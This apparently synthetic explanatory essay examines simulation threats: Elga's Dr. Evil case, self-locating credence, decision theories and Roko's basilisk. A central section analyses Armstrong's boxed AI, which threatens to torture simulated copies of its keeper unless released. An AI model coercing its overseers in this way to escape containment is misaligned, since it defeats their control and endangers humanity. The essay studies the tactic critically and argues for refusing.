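# Should rational agents fear being simulated or manipulated by powerful unseen intelligences?

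## What is the fear, and what ideas does it rest on?

Since the early 2000s, a few academic philosophers and a larger number of writers on internet forums about rationality and artificial intelligence (AI) have asked whether a sensible person should act differently because of a powerful mind that nobody can see. They usually mean a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human, that is out of reach because it lies in the future, in a remote part of space or in another universe. Its power over people here would come from computation. Someone with a big enough computer might run a simulation, a computation so detailed that the minds in it have experiences and cannot tell that a machine is computing them. The simulator, whoever runs the simulation, can decide what happens inside it.

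Most people who have heard of this debate know it through Roko's basilisk, a 2010 forum post about an AI that punishes those who failed to help create it. The post is a poor guide to the other arguments, some of which are older or more careful, and none of which depends on it.

### Four scenarios

In the simplest case, you receive a message from a captor. He has made exact copies of you, all reading the same message now, and he will torture every copy that does not do as he asks. You cannot tell from your experience whether you are the original, who is out of his reach, or one of the copies.

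In the case that made the subject notorious, someone works out alone, without receiving any message, that a superintelligence may exist one day, that it would have wanted to exist sooner, and that it might therefore punish everyone who foresaw this and did not help to build it. If those people have died by then, it could punish simulated copies of them instead.

A different worry concerns an ideal forecaster that considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs compute entire universes. The inhabitants of such a universe might guess that they are part of a forecast, predict accurately until the forecaster relies on them, and then slant a prediction that matters.

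Our own world might also be a simulation. Whoever runs it could use us for their own ends, reward or punish us, or shut the simulation down when it uses too many resources.

In each case, an unseen mind uses computation to steer its victims through their own reasoning. Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, the punishing AI sends no message, and it can't influence a person who never thinks about it. Forum writers call dealings of this kind acausal, meaning that the parties cannot affect each other physically but can reason about each other. Simulators of our own world fit the pattern loosely, since they also have direct power over us and could end everything even if nobody had thought about them. As in the other cases, though, the idea is that we should change our behavior to please them or keep them interested.

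The differences matter more when we judge the arguments. The captor makes a threat in the full sense. He promises to harm you if you don't comply, though doing so would leave him somewhat worse off, and the promise's only purpose is to change what you do. You can at least ask how reliable he is. The victim of the punishing AI has to supply both the threat and the evidence for it by speculating about what such a mind would want. The simulators who slant a forecast do not frighten anyone. Their victim acts in good faith on a false belief, so a firm resolve never to yield to threats gives no protection here, though it might work well against the captor.

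### How the arguments arose

The main ideas appeared within about thirteen years. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argued that we are almost certainly simulated unless nearly all civilisations like ours die out early or never care to simulate their ancestors. He added that people who cannot rule this out would have to consider that their simulators might reward or punish them, perhaps by moral criteria. A year later, Adam Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, presented the classic version of the captor's threat, in which the defenders of the Earth are the captors and a villain on the moon is their target.

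The blogger Rolf Nelson proposed using the same threat against hostile AIs. In *AIXI, draft 0.21* (2007), people announce in advance that any friendly AI they build will simulate the hostile AI they might have built by mistake. A hostile AI could then never be sure whether it was in the real world or being tested in a simulation. Nelson started from Bostrom's argument and seems to have come across Elga's only later, since a blog note from that December, *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), remarks on the similarity between the two schemes.

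In 2010, two posts on LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, again made human beings the target of the threat. Stuart Armstrong imagined an AI locked in a computer that tries to talk its way out by threatening copies of its human gatekeeper, and Roko's post followed in July. The worry about prediction came last, in 2016, when the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how simulated civilisations might gain control of the universal prior, the ideal forecaster's way of assigning probabilities. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later essay on the same argument, claims that such civilisations could arise easily, because a very simple program can specify a lawful universe in which beings with goals appear.

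### Odds, and which person you are

All of this reasoning relies on expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and adding the results. In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, the computer scientist Nick Szabo gives the example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. The expected value is $1 million, so someone who is indifferent to risk and delay should be willing to spend nearly $1 million worth of effort on the chance. The same calculation applies to losses. Szabo offers the example as a warning, because a very unlikely story can justify a great deal of effort if its stakes are large enough, as they are when the story threatens torture by a superintelligence.

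The probability that goes into the sum is often the probability of a self-locating belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is in the world. Most beliefs are only about what the world is like. Elga gives the example of O'Leary, who spends a night locked in the trunk of his car. He knows that he will wake briefly at 1:00 and again at 2:00, and that by the second waking he will have forgotten the first. When he wakes at 1:00, he may know everything about how the night goes and still not know what time it is. He can't work it out from the fact that he remembers no earlier waking, because he wouldn't remember one at 2:00 either.

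Elga uses centred worlds to describe such ignorance exactly. A possible world is a complete way things could be. A centred world is a possible world with a marked individual and a marked time, written as a triple (*w*, *i*, *t*). O'Leary is sure of the world *w* and the individual *i*, but divides his confidence between two values of *t*. A person who has just learned that an exact copy of him exists is sure of *w* and *t*, but has to divide his confidence between two values of *i*.

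Elga argues that centred worlds deserve equal credence (an equal degree of belief) if they belong to the same possible world and feel the same from the inside. With one original and one copy, the probability of being the original is 1 in 2. With 99 copies, it falls to 1 in 100, so a captor can gain leverage by making more copies.

Elga's rule applies only to predicaments in the same possible world. He does not think that you should give equal credence to being an ordinary person and to being a brain in a vat with identical sensations. Those predicaments belong to different possible worlds, and how probable each world is depends on the evidence. A captor who has certainly made 99 copies of you is therefore a serious problem, but on this rule alone, a rumour of such a captor is worrying only to the extent that the rumour is credible.

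### Two puzzles about choice

Knowing the odds is not enough to decide what to do, because philosophers disagree about what makes an act the best choice. Two puzzles show this disagreement.

The physicist William Newcomb devised one of the thought experiments behind this fear, and the philosopher Robert Nozick made it famous in 1969. A glass box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. Yesterday, a predictor who is right 99 times out of 100 put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that one, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

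According to causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best expected effects. Nothing you do today can affect what the predictor did yesterday. If *p* is the probability that the million is already there, the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and both boxes together are worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. A causal reasoner therefore takes both, and nearly always gets $1,000.

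Evidential decision theory is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will go. On this view, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $11,000, so an evidential reasoner takes only the opaque box.

Policy-based theories also recommend taking one box, but for a different reason. They include Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory and the later functional decision theory. On these theories, you should pick the best general rule or procedure, taking into account everyone who predicts or copies it. The predictor has in effect worked out what your procedure leads to, so if it leads to taking one box, the million is there.

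Causal theorists deny that the winnings refute them. They reply that the predictor has set out to reward people for choosing irrationally, and that once she has filled the boxes, anyone does $1,000 better by taking both. Their opponents think something is wrong with a theory of rational choice whose followers can foresee ending up poorer. The dispute remains unsettled after half a century.

The other puzzle is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without communicating. In the version in LessWrong's article on Roko's basilisk, each player gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Suppose your opponent is an exact copy of you, who will make the same move as you for the same reasons. A causal reasoner defects, because defecting pays more whether the copy cooperates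 ($15 rather than $10) or defects ($1 rather than nothing). The copy defects too, so each gets $1. An evidential or policy-based reasoner cooperates, as does the copy, and each gets $10.

The evidential and policy-based theories have agreed so far, but small changes to the puzzles make them disagree. Suppose you play a stranger instead of your copy. The stranger had the same upbringing as you and, for that reason, matches your move nine times out of ten. Cooperators would average $9 and defectors $2.40, so on the usual reading an evidential reasoner cooperates. For a policy-based reasoner, it matters why the moves match. If the stranger neither reasons as you do nor predicts your reasoning, your choice of procedure makes no difference to the stranger's move, so defecting is better. Some evidential theorists deny that the two theories must disagree here, because they think that once you have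 noticed your own inclinations, your choice tells you nothing more about the stranger.

In another version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large one only if she expects you to take it alone on seeing it full, and you see a million dollars in it. An evidential reasoner already knows the million is there, so he takes both boxes, and because the predictor can foresee this, he will seldom find the large box full. A policy-based reasoner, at least on the updateless and functional versions, leaves the $1,000 in the other box, because the predictor fills the large box for people who follow that rule. Someone who has already received a threat is in much the same position. Refusing may look much worse than giving in now, even if a rule of refusing might have been the best one to have beforehand.

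The captor's threat matters to a causal reasoner as much as to anyone, because if you are one of his copies, your refusal will cause your torture. The punishing AI's motive is harder to explain. By the time it exists, people have already helped or failed to help, and as the LessWrong article points out, a causal reasoner in its place would see no use in spending resources on a past decision. So the argument works only if the AI reasons in some other way.

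Uncertainty about self-location can also lead the theories to recommend the same choice. If Newcomb's predictor makes her forecast by running a detailed simulation of you and watching what it does, you may be that simulation, and your choice would then cause what goes into the opaque box. If you give that a probability of one half, and care about the money the original will receive, even causal reasoning favours taking one box, because a one-half chance of causing the original to receive $1 million easily outweighs a one-half chance of losing $1,000.

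### Can a computation have experiences?

That last piece of reasoning assumes that a simulation could be in your position, with a point of view and the same apparent experiences. Bostrom states this assumption openly and calls it substrate-independence. It holds that the right pattern of computation gives rise to experience, and that silicon could carry the pattern as well as nerve cells do. He needs only a modest form of it, that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in fine detail, for example down to the individual synapse, the junction between two nerve cells. He does not claim that a program that talks like a person must be conscious. Bostrom calls the modest form widely accepted but does not argue for it.

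The philosopher John Searle was the best-known opponent of this assumption. He often pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of a brain to produce a mind. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch reject the assumption for a different reason. According to their integrated information theory, experience depends on a system's physical causal structure, and a conventional digital computer has the wrong structure whatever program it runs.

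The forum essay *Simulation hypothesis and substrate-independence of mental states* makes the more radical argument that a simulation only shows an observer how a system develops over time and doesn't create that system, so changing the simulation does nothing to the thing simulated. On this view, a captor who torments a simulation harms nobody. But a running computer is also a physical object going through a process of its own, and the two sides disagree about whether that process is enough for experience.

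Even a sound argument against conscious computers might not rule out that we are in a simulation. A reader commenting on another forum post, *We are not living in a simulation*, objected that such an argument could show at most that we cannot create a simulation, not that we are outside one, because nobody knows what physics would hold in the simulators' world. The objection is fair when applied to anyone who might be simulating our world. It doesn't apply to a captor on Earth, because the captor's machines would obey the physics we know.

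If computed minds feel nothing, then anyone who feels anything can be sure of not being one, and a captor who has only computers can no longer threaten them with the possibility that they are simulated. The threat from Elga's captors would still work, because their duplicate lives in a replica of the villain's base and Elga never says the duplicate is a program. A punishing AI could still punish people who are alive when it arrives. The slanted forecast does not require any conscious experience, because beings that calculate, pursue goals and act on them could mislead the forecaster just as well without feeling anything.

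## Should you give in if someone threatens copies of you?

In Elga's story, Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, ready to launch a bomb that would destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a letter explaining that it has built a replica of the battlestation in its laboratory and put a duplicate of him inside. The duplicate, called Dup, has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, including reading the letter. If Dup takes the steps that would shut down the real battlestation and surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

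Dr. Evil doesn't care what happens to duplicates, so he could have resolved beforehand to stay certain of who he is and ignore any such letter. Elga thinks it would be irrational to keep that resolution. Once the letter arrives, Dr. Evil should think he is just as likely to be Dup as Dr. Evil, and since his plans aren't worth the risk of torture, he should surrender.

Dr. Evil cannot use his memories to tell whether he is the original or Dup, because Dup also remembers growing up as a young villain. He can trust that the events he remembers happened to Dr. Evil without concluding that they happened to him. Elga compares him to someone who knows that he has received another person's childhood memories, including one of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. That person should believe that somebody once held the bear, but that he himself never did.

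### The argument for even odds

So far this shows only that Dr. Evil should be unsure. To get an exact probability, Elga imagines a man called Al. Al knows that researchers will duplicate him while he sleeps, and that he and the duplicate will wake in states that feel just the same. When he wakes, how confident should he be that he is Al?

Elga adds a coin toss that has no effect on the duplication. The coin has a 10% chance of landing heads, and the researchers duplicate Al however it lands. On waking, he could be in any of four predicaments: HA (the coin landed heads and he is Al), HD (heads, and he is the duplicate), TA (tails, and he is Al) or TD (tails, and he is the duplicate). Three equations describe the credences he ought to have, where H stands for heads and the upright bar means "given that":

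(1) P(H) = 10%

(2) P(H | HA or TA) = 10%

(3) P(H | HA or TD) = 10%

Equation (1) holds because Al knew the coin's chances and has learned nothing about how it landed. Equation (2) holds because the coin toss made no difference to the duplication, so learning that he is Al would give him no evidence about how the coin landed. Equation (3) is the controversial one. It implies that Al should still give heads a probability of 10% after learning that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

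By (2), the probability of HA is a tenth of the combined probability of HA and TA. By (3), it is also a tenth of the combined probability of HA and TD. TA and TD must therefore be equally probable, and since tails has a total probability of 90%, each gets 45%. By (2), HA then gets 5%, which leaves 5% for HD.

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

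Each column adds up to 50%.

To defend (3), Elga changes the end of the experiment so that the researchers let only one of the two men wake and put the other in a coma. Al wakes if the coin lands heads, and the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Whoever wakes has the information that (3) describes. Before he fell asleep, Al gave heads 10%, and he knew that someone would wake up feeling like this however the coin landed, so waking seems to give him no evidence about how it landed. If he trusted his memories instead, he would think he was Al and conclude that the coin had landed heads. But he could have predicted that whoever woke would think so, even though tails was nine times as likely.

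In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) found a loophole in the wording of the principle. A centred world specifies every detail, including the half-life of every element. Someone who has heard of a new element without learning its half-life has to spread his credence over infinitely many exact values, which leaves each centred world with a credence of zero. These credences are all equal, so he obeys the principle even if he is certain that he is the original. Dr. Evil could therefore escape the threat just by hearing about the element. Weatherson closes the loophole by comparing broader descriptions, such as "I am the original" and "I am the duplicate", and thinks that Elga ought to accept the change.

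### Why most people can ignore the brain in a vat

The indifference principle applies to brains in vats that feel just as you do if they exist in this world, but not if they exist only in other possible worlds. Elga illustrates this with a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that they are all running a program called "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that some of them feel exactly as he does, he should wonder whether he is one of them, and if there are very many, he should be confident that he is.

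Most people have never found such a room, and Elga thinks they can reasonably presume that they are not brains in vats, even though no evidence rules it out. The maintenance man already believes that the brains exist and is unsure only which of the room's occupants he is, so he can't reasonably make a similar presumption.

The presumption protects people only while they lack good evidence of duplicates. Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, point out that science might supply such evidence. Certain cosmological theories predict enormous numbers of Boltzmann brains, which form by chance, have a random experience and vanish. If most minds with his evidence were Boltzmann brains, a believer in indifference couldn't both accept the theory and remain confident that he was an ordinary person. He would have to doubt either the theory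 or his own senses. Similarly, someone who receives a threat can stay confident that he is the original only if he doubts that the copies exist.

### The AI in the box

In Armstrong's 2010 forum post, an AI locked in a computer has been talking to its keeper, Dave, through a crude text terminal. As Dave gets up to leave, the AI tells him that unless he releases it, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him. It will start them in the situation he was in five minutes ago, replay his experiences since then and inflict a thousand subjective years of torture on each copy that refuses to release it. Then it asks how certain he is that he is outside the computer. Armstrong also asked readers to suppose that they knew from the AI's design that it was trustworthy. The blogger Scott Alexander later called the trick "simulation capture".

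Suppose that there are *N* copies and one original, and that Dave cares only about himself. By the indifference principle, his credence that he is the original is 1/(*N* + 1). Let *T* be how bad the torture would be for him, and *L* how much he personally would lose if the AI got out. Refusing hurts him only if he is a copy, so its expected cost is *T* × *N*/(*N* + 1). Giving in hurts him only if he is the original, so its expected cost is *L*/(*N* + 1). Giving in is better whenever

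*N* × *T* > *L*.

For Dr. Evil, *N* is 1, so he should surrender if torture would be worse for him than the failure of his plans. With three million copies, Dave should give in unless the AI's escape would be more than three million times as bad for him as a thousand years of torture. The AI would have to torture him for more than three billion years to do that much harm.

The calculation changes a great deal if Dave cares about other people, because *L* then includes whatever the AI would do to humanity. Suppose also that he cares about his copies as much as about himself, and that they will all decide as he does because they are exact copies. He must then choose between letting *N* people be tortured and letting the AI escape. He can make this choice without knowing whether he is the original or a copy, so the argument no longer needs the indifference principle. He faces the same kind of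 decision as in an ordinary hostage crisis, but with an unusually large number of hostages.

As a rough comparison, three million copies tortured for a thousand years each would suffer for three billion years in all. If the AI killed all of the roughly eight billion people alive, and they had forty years left on average, it would destroy 320 billion years of life. Refusing would then do less harm unless a year of torture is more than about a hundred times as bad as the loss of a year of life. Some people may think it is, and the AI could always threaten more copies. But the case for refusing is stronger if we also count the people who would have been born later, and the chance that the AI might keep torturing once it was free. An AI that tortures millions of people to get its way is hard to trust with more computers. Dave should refuse unless he has strong evidence that the AI would be harmless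 outside the box.

This conflict is hard to see in Dr. Evil's case because his captors are defending the Earth. If he cared about other people, he would surrender without any threat. The step from "they will torture copies of me" to "they may torture me" is needed only for someone who cares much more about himself than about his copies.

### Is the indifference principle true?

A selfish keeper therefore has the most to gain if the principle is false. Feraz Azhar, Alan Guth and Mohammad Hossein Namjoo argued in 2022 that the proof is circular, because the coma case supports (3) only if Al has already accepted even odds. Suppose that when both men wake, Al's credence that he is Al is *a*. In the coma version, he also learns that he is either Al with heads or the duplicate with tails. Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, gives his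 new credence in heads as

0.1*a* / (0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)).

This equals 10% only if *a* is one half. If Al was 90% confident that he was Al, his credence in heads rises to 50%, without any inconsistency. Elga replied by email that (3) could be an undefended premise if it was plausible in its own right. His critics agreed that this would remove the circularity, but they did not find (3) plausible. They accept his conclusion as a reasonable default when nothing favours either identity, but deny that he has proved it.

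Standard probability theory doesn't settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* explains that the usual Bayesian rule for updating beliefs cannot represent a change from certainty to doubt, such as Al's when he goes to sleep certain that he is Al and wakes up unsure.

In *Center Indifference and Skepticism*, Builes offers a different reason for even odds. Suppose you and your duplicate are in two identical rooms, a torturer will soon enter the second, and you are both inclined to think you are in the first. Each of you believes that you are probably safe and the other will probably suffer, although you have exactly the same evidence. Giving each room even odds removes this strange disagreement. The argument counts against giving yourself the better chance, but you would also avoid the disagreement if you both declined to name any odds.

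Weatherson recommends something close to that. He relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, familiar from the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces a risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody has comparable grounds for an exact probability. Weatherson thinks Al's identity is uncertain in the same way, and that Elga's principle turns ignorance into precise odds. Al can treat both hypotheses alike by giving each the same range of credences, perhaps from 20% to 80%, or even from 0 to 100%.

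This also gives Weatherson a reply to the coma argument. Jane knows that Mack picked his horse in a six-horse race by rolling a fair die, but she knows nothing about the horses. She gives the die a one in six chance of having landed on 2. Then she hears Mack celebrating his win, which tells her that the die landed on 2 if and only if horse 2 won. She has no idea how likely horse 2 was to win, so her credence about the die becomes vague too. Waking from the experiment ties the coin to Al's identity in the same way. Even if he has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, that doesn't give him a reason to keep it at exactly 10%.

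Having a vague credence that he is Dup gives Dr. Evil only limited protection. If that credence covers the whole range from 0 to 100%, a cautious rule that compares worst cases still tells him to surrender, because torture is worse than the failure of his plans. But the captor can no longer gain leverage by making more copies, since the worst cases are the same with one copy as with several million. Builes objects that any narrower range would be arbitrary and that the full range has the odd consequence that, on the usual interpretation, you would not be more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that you are in the first room.

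Weatherson also describes cases in which the principle seems to give absurd results. In one, Dr. Evil duplicates a student called Dakota 999 times and puts the thousand Dakotas in numbered cells whose colours change gradually from green through blue, red and yellow back to green. Nobody can tell neighbouring cells apart, so under the principle each Dakota should think she is as likely to be in any given cell as in the next one. Applied from cell to cell, this implies that a Dakota looking at a green wall should think she is as likely to be in the red cell as in the green one. Weatherson grants two good ways out. One is to deny that neighbouring colours really are indistinguishable. The other is to apply the principle only when two predicaments are indistinguishable from exactly the same set of predicaments, which is not true of neighbouring cells.

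Infinitely many duplicates create further problems. Dr. Evil makes infinitely many immortal duplicates of Morgan and numbers them in invisible ink on their left legs. Every fifty years he wipes each one's memory and records the number of wipes on her right leg. If Morgan gives every possible left-leg number the same credence, that credence has to be zero, yet she is certain to have some number. This violates countable additivity, the rule that the probability that at least one of a list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true, even an infinite list, equals the sum of their probabilities. Comparing her two numbers leads to a worse problem. If she learned that the left one was 57, only 58 of the infinitely many possible right-leg numbers would be no larger, so she would be certain that the right one was larger. If she learned the right one first, the same reasoning would make her certain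 that the left one was at least as large.

Builes replies that countable additivity may be false, or that one can restrict the principle to worlds with finitely many candidates. Weatherson gives another case, which the restriction does not obviously handle. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on 6. Otherwise he lets Odysseus go for now, makes two duplicates who hear the same story, and rolls again. If he gets a 6, he tortures both duplicates. If not, he makes two duplicates of each, and so on until he gets a 6. Each Odysseus who hears the story can reason that the next roll gives him a one in six chance of torture. But if there are one, three or seven Odysseuses in all, Dr. Evil tortures one, two or four of them, which is always more than half. The two calculations disagree even though each of these totals is finite. They can agree again if Dr. Evil has to stop after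 a fixed number of rounds, as any captor with a limited computer would, so the puzzles about infinity are a weak defence against ordinary threats.

A selfish keeper could try to justify refusing on more general grounds. In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) argues that no assignment of purely self-locating credences is rationally compelling, not even an equal one, because in practice such credences only express a person's goals. On that view, Dr. Evil makes no mistake whether he surrenders or acts as though he were certainly the original.

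Dogramaci and colleagues examine a rule that favours people who are not deceived. If the rule discounts deceived people by a factor of ten, a captor can restore his leverage by making ten times as many copies. The rule also has strange effects. Suppose you are about to look at a wall that you know will appear red, and there is a tiny chance of trick lighting. Under the rule, just opening your eyes would make you more confident that the lighting was normal. It is also unclear whether a copy counts as deceived if he has read the captor's letter and so knows that he may be a copy.

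### The brain race

Elga is not entirely comfortable with his own conclusion, because it would have allowed Dr. Evil to protect himself in advance. Dr. Evil could have filled the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state as his own, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. With 300 of these brains, he could have been any of 302 individuals when the letter arrived. Surrendering would lead to torture for 300 of them and refusing would lead to torture only for Dup, so he ought to refuse. He couldn't rule out being one of the brains in vats by remembering that he had installed them, since they would remember it too. The Force could have countered this plan in advance with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil could have responded with millions. Elga calls this a "brain race" and dislikes the thought that the Earth's fate might depend on it.

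A reader of Armstrong's post suggested countering the threat with an offer of reward. Dave promises that if he ever builds a superintelligence, he will have it use a large part of a galaxy's resources to simulate copies of him as he is now, and give a blissful life to those that refuse to release the boxed AI. A boxed AI can run relatively few copies, so Dave is more likely to be a copy who gains by refusing than one who suffers for it.

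If there are *M* rewarded copies and each reward is worth *R*, a selfish Dave should refuse when

*M* × *R* + *L* > *N* × *T*.

The rewards are likely to be much smaller than the punishments. If a blissful life is only a thousandth as good as the torture is bad, Dave needs about a thousand rewarded copies for each one the AI threatens. For people who think no amount of happiness can make up for torture, no number of rewarded copies would be enough.

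Dave would also have to keep his promise long after the danger had passed, and release at least one superintelligence to do so. The boxed AI can promise in turn that if it ever escapes by other means, it will use its new computers to punish copies of anyone who refused. The advantage would then go to whichever was more likely to control more computers in the future, but neither can demonstrate this in a conversation at a terminal.

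The value of these promises may depend on the nature of time. Builes applies his version of the principle only to people who exist. Presentists believe that only the present exists, so for them the principle doesn't cover the possibility that you are one of the copies somebody will make next century. Eternalists believe that past and future people exist too, so they have to include those copies. Both have to take Dup into account, since he is reading the letter at the same time as Dr. Evil.

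### Could the AI do it, and would it?

Dr. Evil can trust the Force because the story rules out lies, but a keeper facing a real AI would not have that assurance. If he gives a probability *q* to the existence of the copies, his credence that he is one of them cannot be higher than *q*, however many the AI claims to have. Suppose that *q* is 1%. A selfish Dave then weighs a 1% chance of torture if he refuses against a 99% chance of causing his own loss if he gives in. He should refuse unless the torture would be more than 99 times as bad as the loss. A thousand years of torture might well be that bad, so mild scepticism is not enough to protect a selfish keeper, though a keeper who cares about humanity has much less need of scepticism.

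Another common reply is that the AI does not know enough about Dave to copy him. Even with enough computing power, it is hard to see how it could recover his childhood from a conversation over a text terminal. Some of Armstrong's readers answered that the copies would not have to be accurate. An invented keeper with false childhood memories would have nothing to check them against, and would find them as convincing as Dave finds his.

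On Elga's principle, though, accuracy does matter. If the AI knows nothing about the real keeper's childhood, it is very unlikely to make a copy that remembers the same one. Suppose Dave remembers growing up by the sea. Either he is the real keeper, in a world where the keeper grew up by the sea, or he is an invention, in a world where the real keeper probably grew up somewhere else. These are different possible worlds, so the principle does not require him to give them equal credence. He can dismiss the second possibility as he would other stories about brains in vats.

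A stronger form of indifference brings the worry back. It assigns the same probability to being each person in a given world, before taking their experiences into account. Dogramaci and colleagues imagine ten possible worlds, each with ten people who have ten different kinds of experience. In every world nine people are deceived, and the one who isn't differs from world to world. Nobody has a duplicate in his own world, but if the worlds are equally likely, the stronger principle implies that everyone should be 90% confident that he is deceived. If the ten people are replaced with one keeper and several million inventions, Dave should be almost certain that he is an invention. How much the AI's ignorance should reassure him therefore depends on which form of indifference is right, and Elga defended only the weaker one.

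The AI also has no clear reason to carry out its threat. Once Dave has refused, torturing copies takes computing time that could go to planning another escape, and Dave can't see whether the AI is doing it. The copies can't release the AI, so their decisions only help it predict what the original Dave will do. A bluff is therefore more likely than a real threat, unless the AI has committed itself in advance or has a reputation to protect. The Philosophy Defense Force does have such a reputation, since its letters work only because it never lies.

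Yudkowsky answered that he would always press the reset button, and that any AI able to simulate him would know this and see no point in threatening him. Another reader pointed out that the AI could still torture many people very like Yudkowsky except that they did not press the button.

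## What was Roko's basilisk, and why is it thought to fail?

In July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko described an AI whose threat people could work out for themselves before it existed. It would not have to say anything to them, unlike Armstrong's boxed AI, which has to talk to its keeper.

Roko was writing for people who worried about existential risks, dangers that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Many thought the worst was a badly designed superintelligence, and some gave money to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), where Yudkowsky worked on how to make a safe one. Yudkowsky had suggested that a safe AI should pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and were wiser. Roko asked how such an AI would treat people who had known about the risks but kept some of their money.

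### Roko's argument

With the unstated steps filled in, his reasoning runs as follows:

1. Someone may one day build a superintelligence that pursues humanity's extrapolated wishes.
2. That AI would want people to have given as much money as possible to reducing existential risks, because their gifts would have made a good outcome more likely.
3. People who expected it to punish them for holding back would give more.
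4. The AI would reason acausally, so it would treat those extra gifts as a reason to punish people, even though the time for giving would be over.
5. People who have thought about the AI can predict its behaviour well enough for the threat to influence them.
6. Its values would permit the punishment, because it would weigh the suffering of a few people against the survival of everyone.
7. The AI would therefore punish anyone who knew about the risks and gave less than their whole disposable income.
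8. Such an AI would be terrible by our own standards, so nobody should build it.

Roko was more tentative than this. In the passage that LessWrong quotes, he calls the punishment an "ominous possibility" and writes that the AI may have committed itself to it.

Many retellings leave out the last step and present the post as an appeal for money. Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, corrects them by quoting an exchange from the original comments. A reader called Gerard pointed out that threats of torture were more likely to make people storm SIAI's gates than donate. Roko answered, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted SIAI to replace coherent extrapolated volition with a goal that could never lead an AI to threaten the people trying to reduce the risks.

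The mistake is easy to make because both readings start from the claim that this AI would punish people who had not helped. Someone who is sure the AI is coming might conclude that they should help. Roko thought people could still choose what to build, and concluded that they should build something else.

### Alice and Bob

Steps 4 and 5 are the strangest part of the argument, and LessWrong explains them with two agents who live at different times. Alice, who lives first, has read the complete source code of Bob, a program that does not exist yet, and is certain that somebody will run it one day. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. Alice therefore has a reason to leave the money, although Bob has never sent her a message.

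Some invented numbers show why it matters how Bob reasons. Suppose the money is worth 10 to each of them, Alice would lose 100 if Bob punished her, and Bob would lose 1 by doing so. By the time Bob runs, Alice has either paid or not. If he is a causal reasoner, he would never punish her, because he would lose 1 and gain nothing. Alice can see this in his code, so she keeps her money.

A policy-based Bob picks the general rule that would serve him best, given that Alice can read it. He chooses to punish people who don't pay, because Alice would then rather lose 10 than 100, and he gets 10 without having to spend 1 on punishing her, whereas a rule of never punishing would get him 0. Although Alice acts first, she is responding to a rule she has already read, so Bob has the first-mover advantage.

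A later agent could seem to blackmail an earlier one in this way, but it doesn't follow that Alice should pay. If she had a firm rule of refusing and Bob took account of it, he could only lose 1 by threatening her, so he would do better to leave her alone. Nobody has proved that following a policy-based theory means giving in to blackmail.

### Would a real AI be in Bob's position?

LessWrong users objected in 2010 that the AI would gain nothing by punishing people after the fact. In a 2014 Reddit discussion, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle, but he did not think it settled the matter. The objection relies on causal decision theory, which also tells you to defect against an exact copy of yourself in a prisoner's dilemma. If you think you should cooperate because your copy's choice will match yours, you already accept that a choice can matter for reasons other than its effects.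 You then can't dismiss Roko's AI just because the future does not cause the past. Whatever decision theory you accept, you could still dismiss the AI if you knew it would reason causally, but Roko had assumed that it would not.

The next obstacle, which does not depend on anyone's decision theory, is that someone who read Roko's post in 2010 could not read the future AI's code. Alice has read Bob's code, so her behaviour depends on what he will really do, and this gives Bob a reason to be one program and not another. If Roko's post frightened a reader into giving money, it would have done so whether or not the AI that eventually arrived was going to punish anybody. The AI has no reason to punish people if their behaviour would have been the same anyway. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to get into Alice's position even by trying.

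A rough prediction might seem enough. One worried LessWrong reader asked why the AI should not reason that torture would make people slightly more likely to cooperate, and that this might justify it if the AI's own existence was at stake. People can also predict some things about a mind without inspecting it. You can predict what a calculator will display for 7 × 8 without seeing its circuit diagram, because you can work out the answer yourself. Similarly, if Roko's argument were valid, a person and a superintelligence might both reach its conclusion.

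But the AI benefits from people's guesses about whether it will punish them only if they would have guessed differently had it been going to act differently, and it is hard to see how a guess based on a forum post could depend on the AI's actions in that way. The question of whether it would punish them also has no fixed answer. Whether punishment benefits the AI depends on how people respond to the prospect of it, which depends on whether they expect it, and the AI can avoid the effort of punishing them by letting them worry and then doing nothing.

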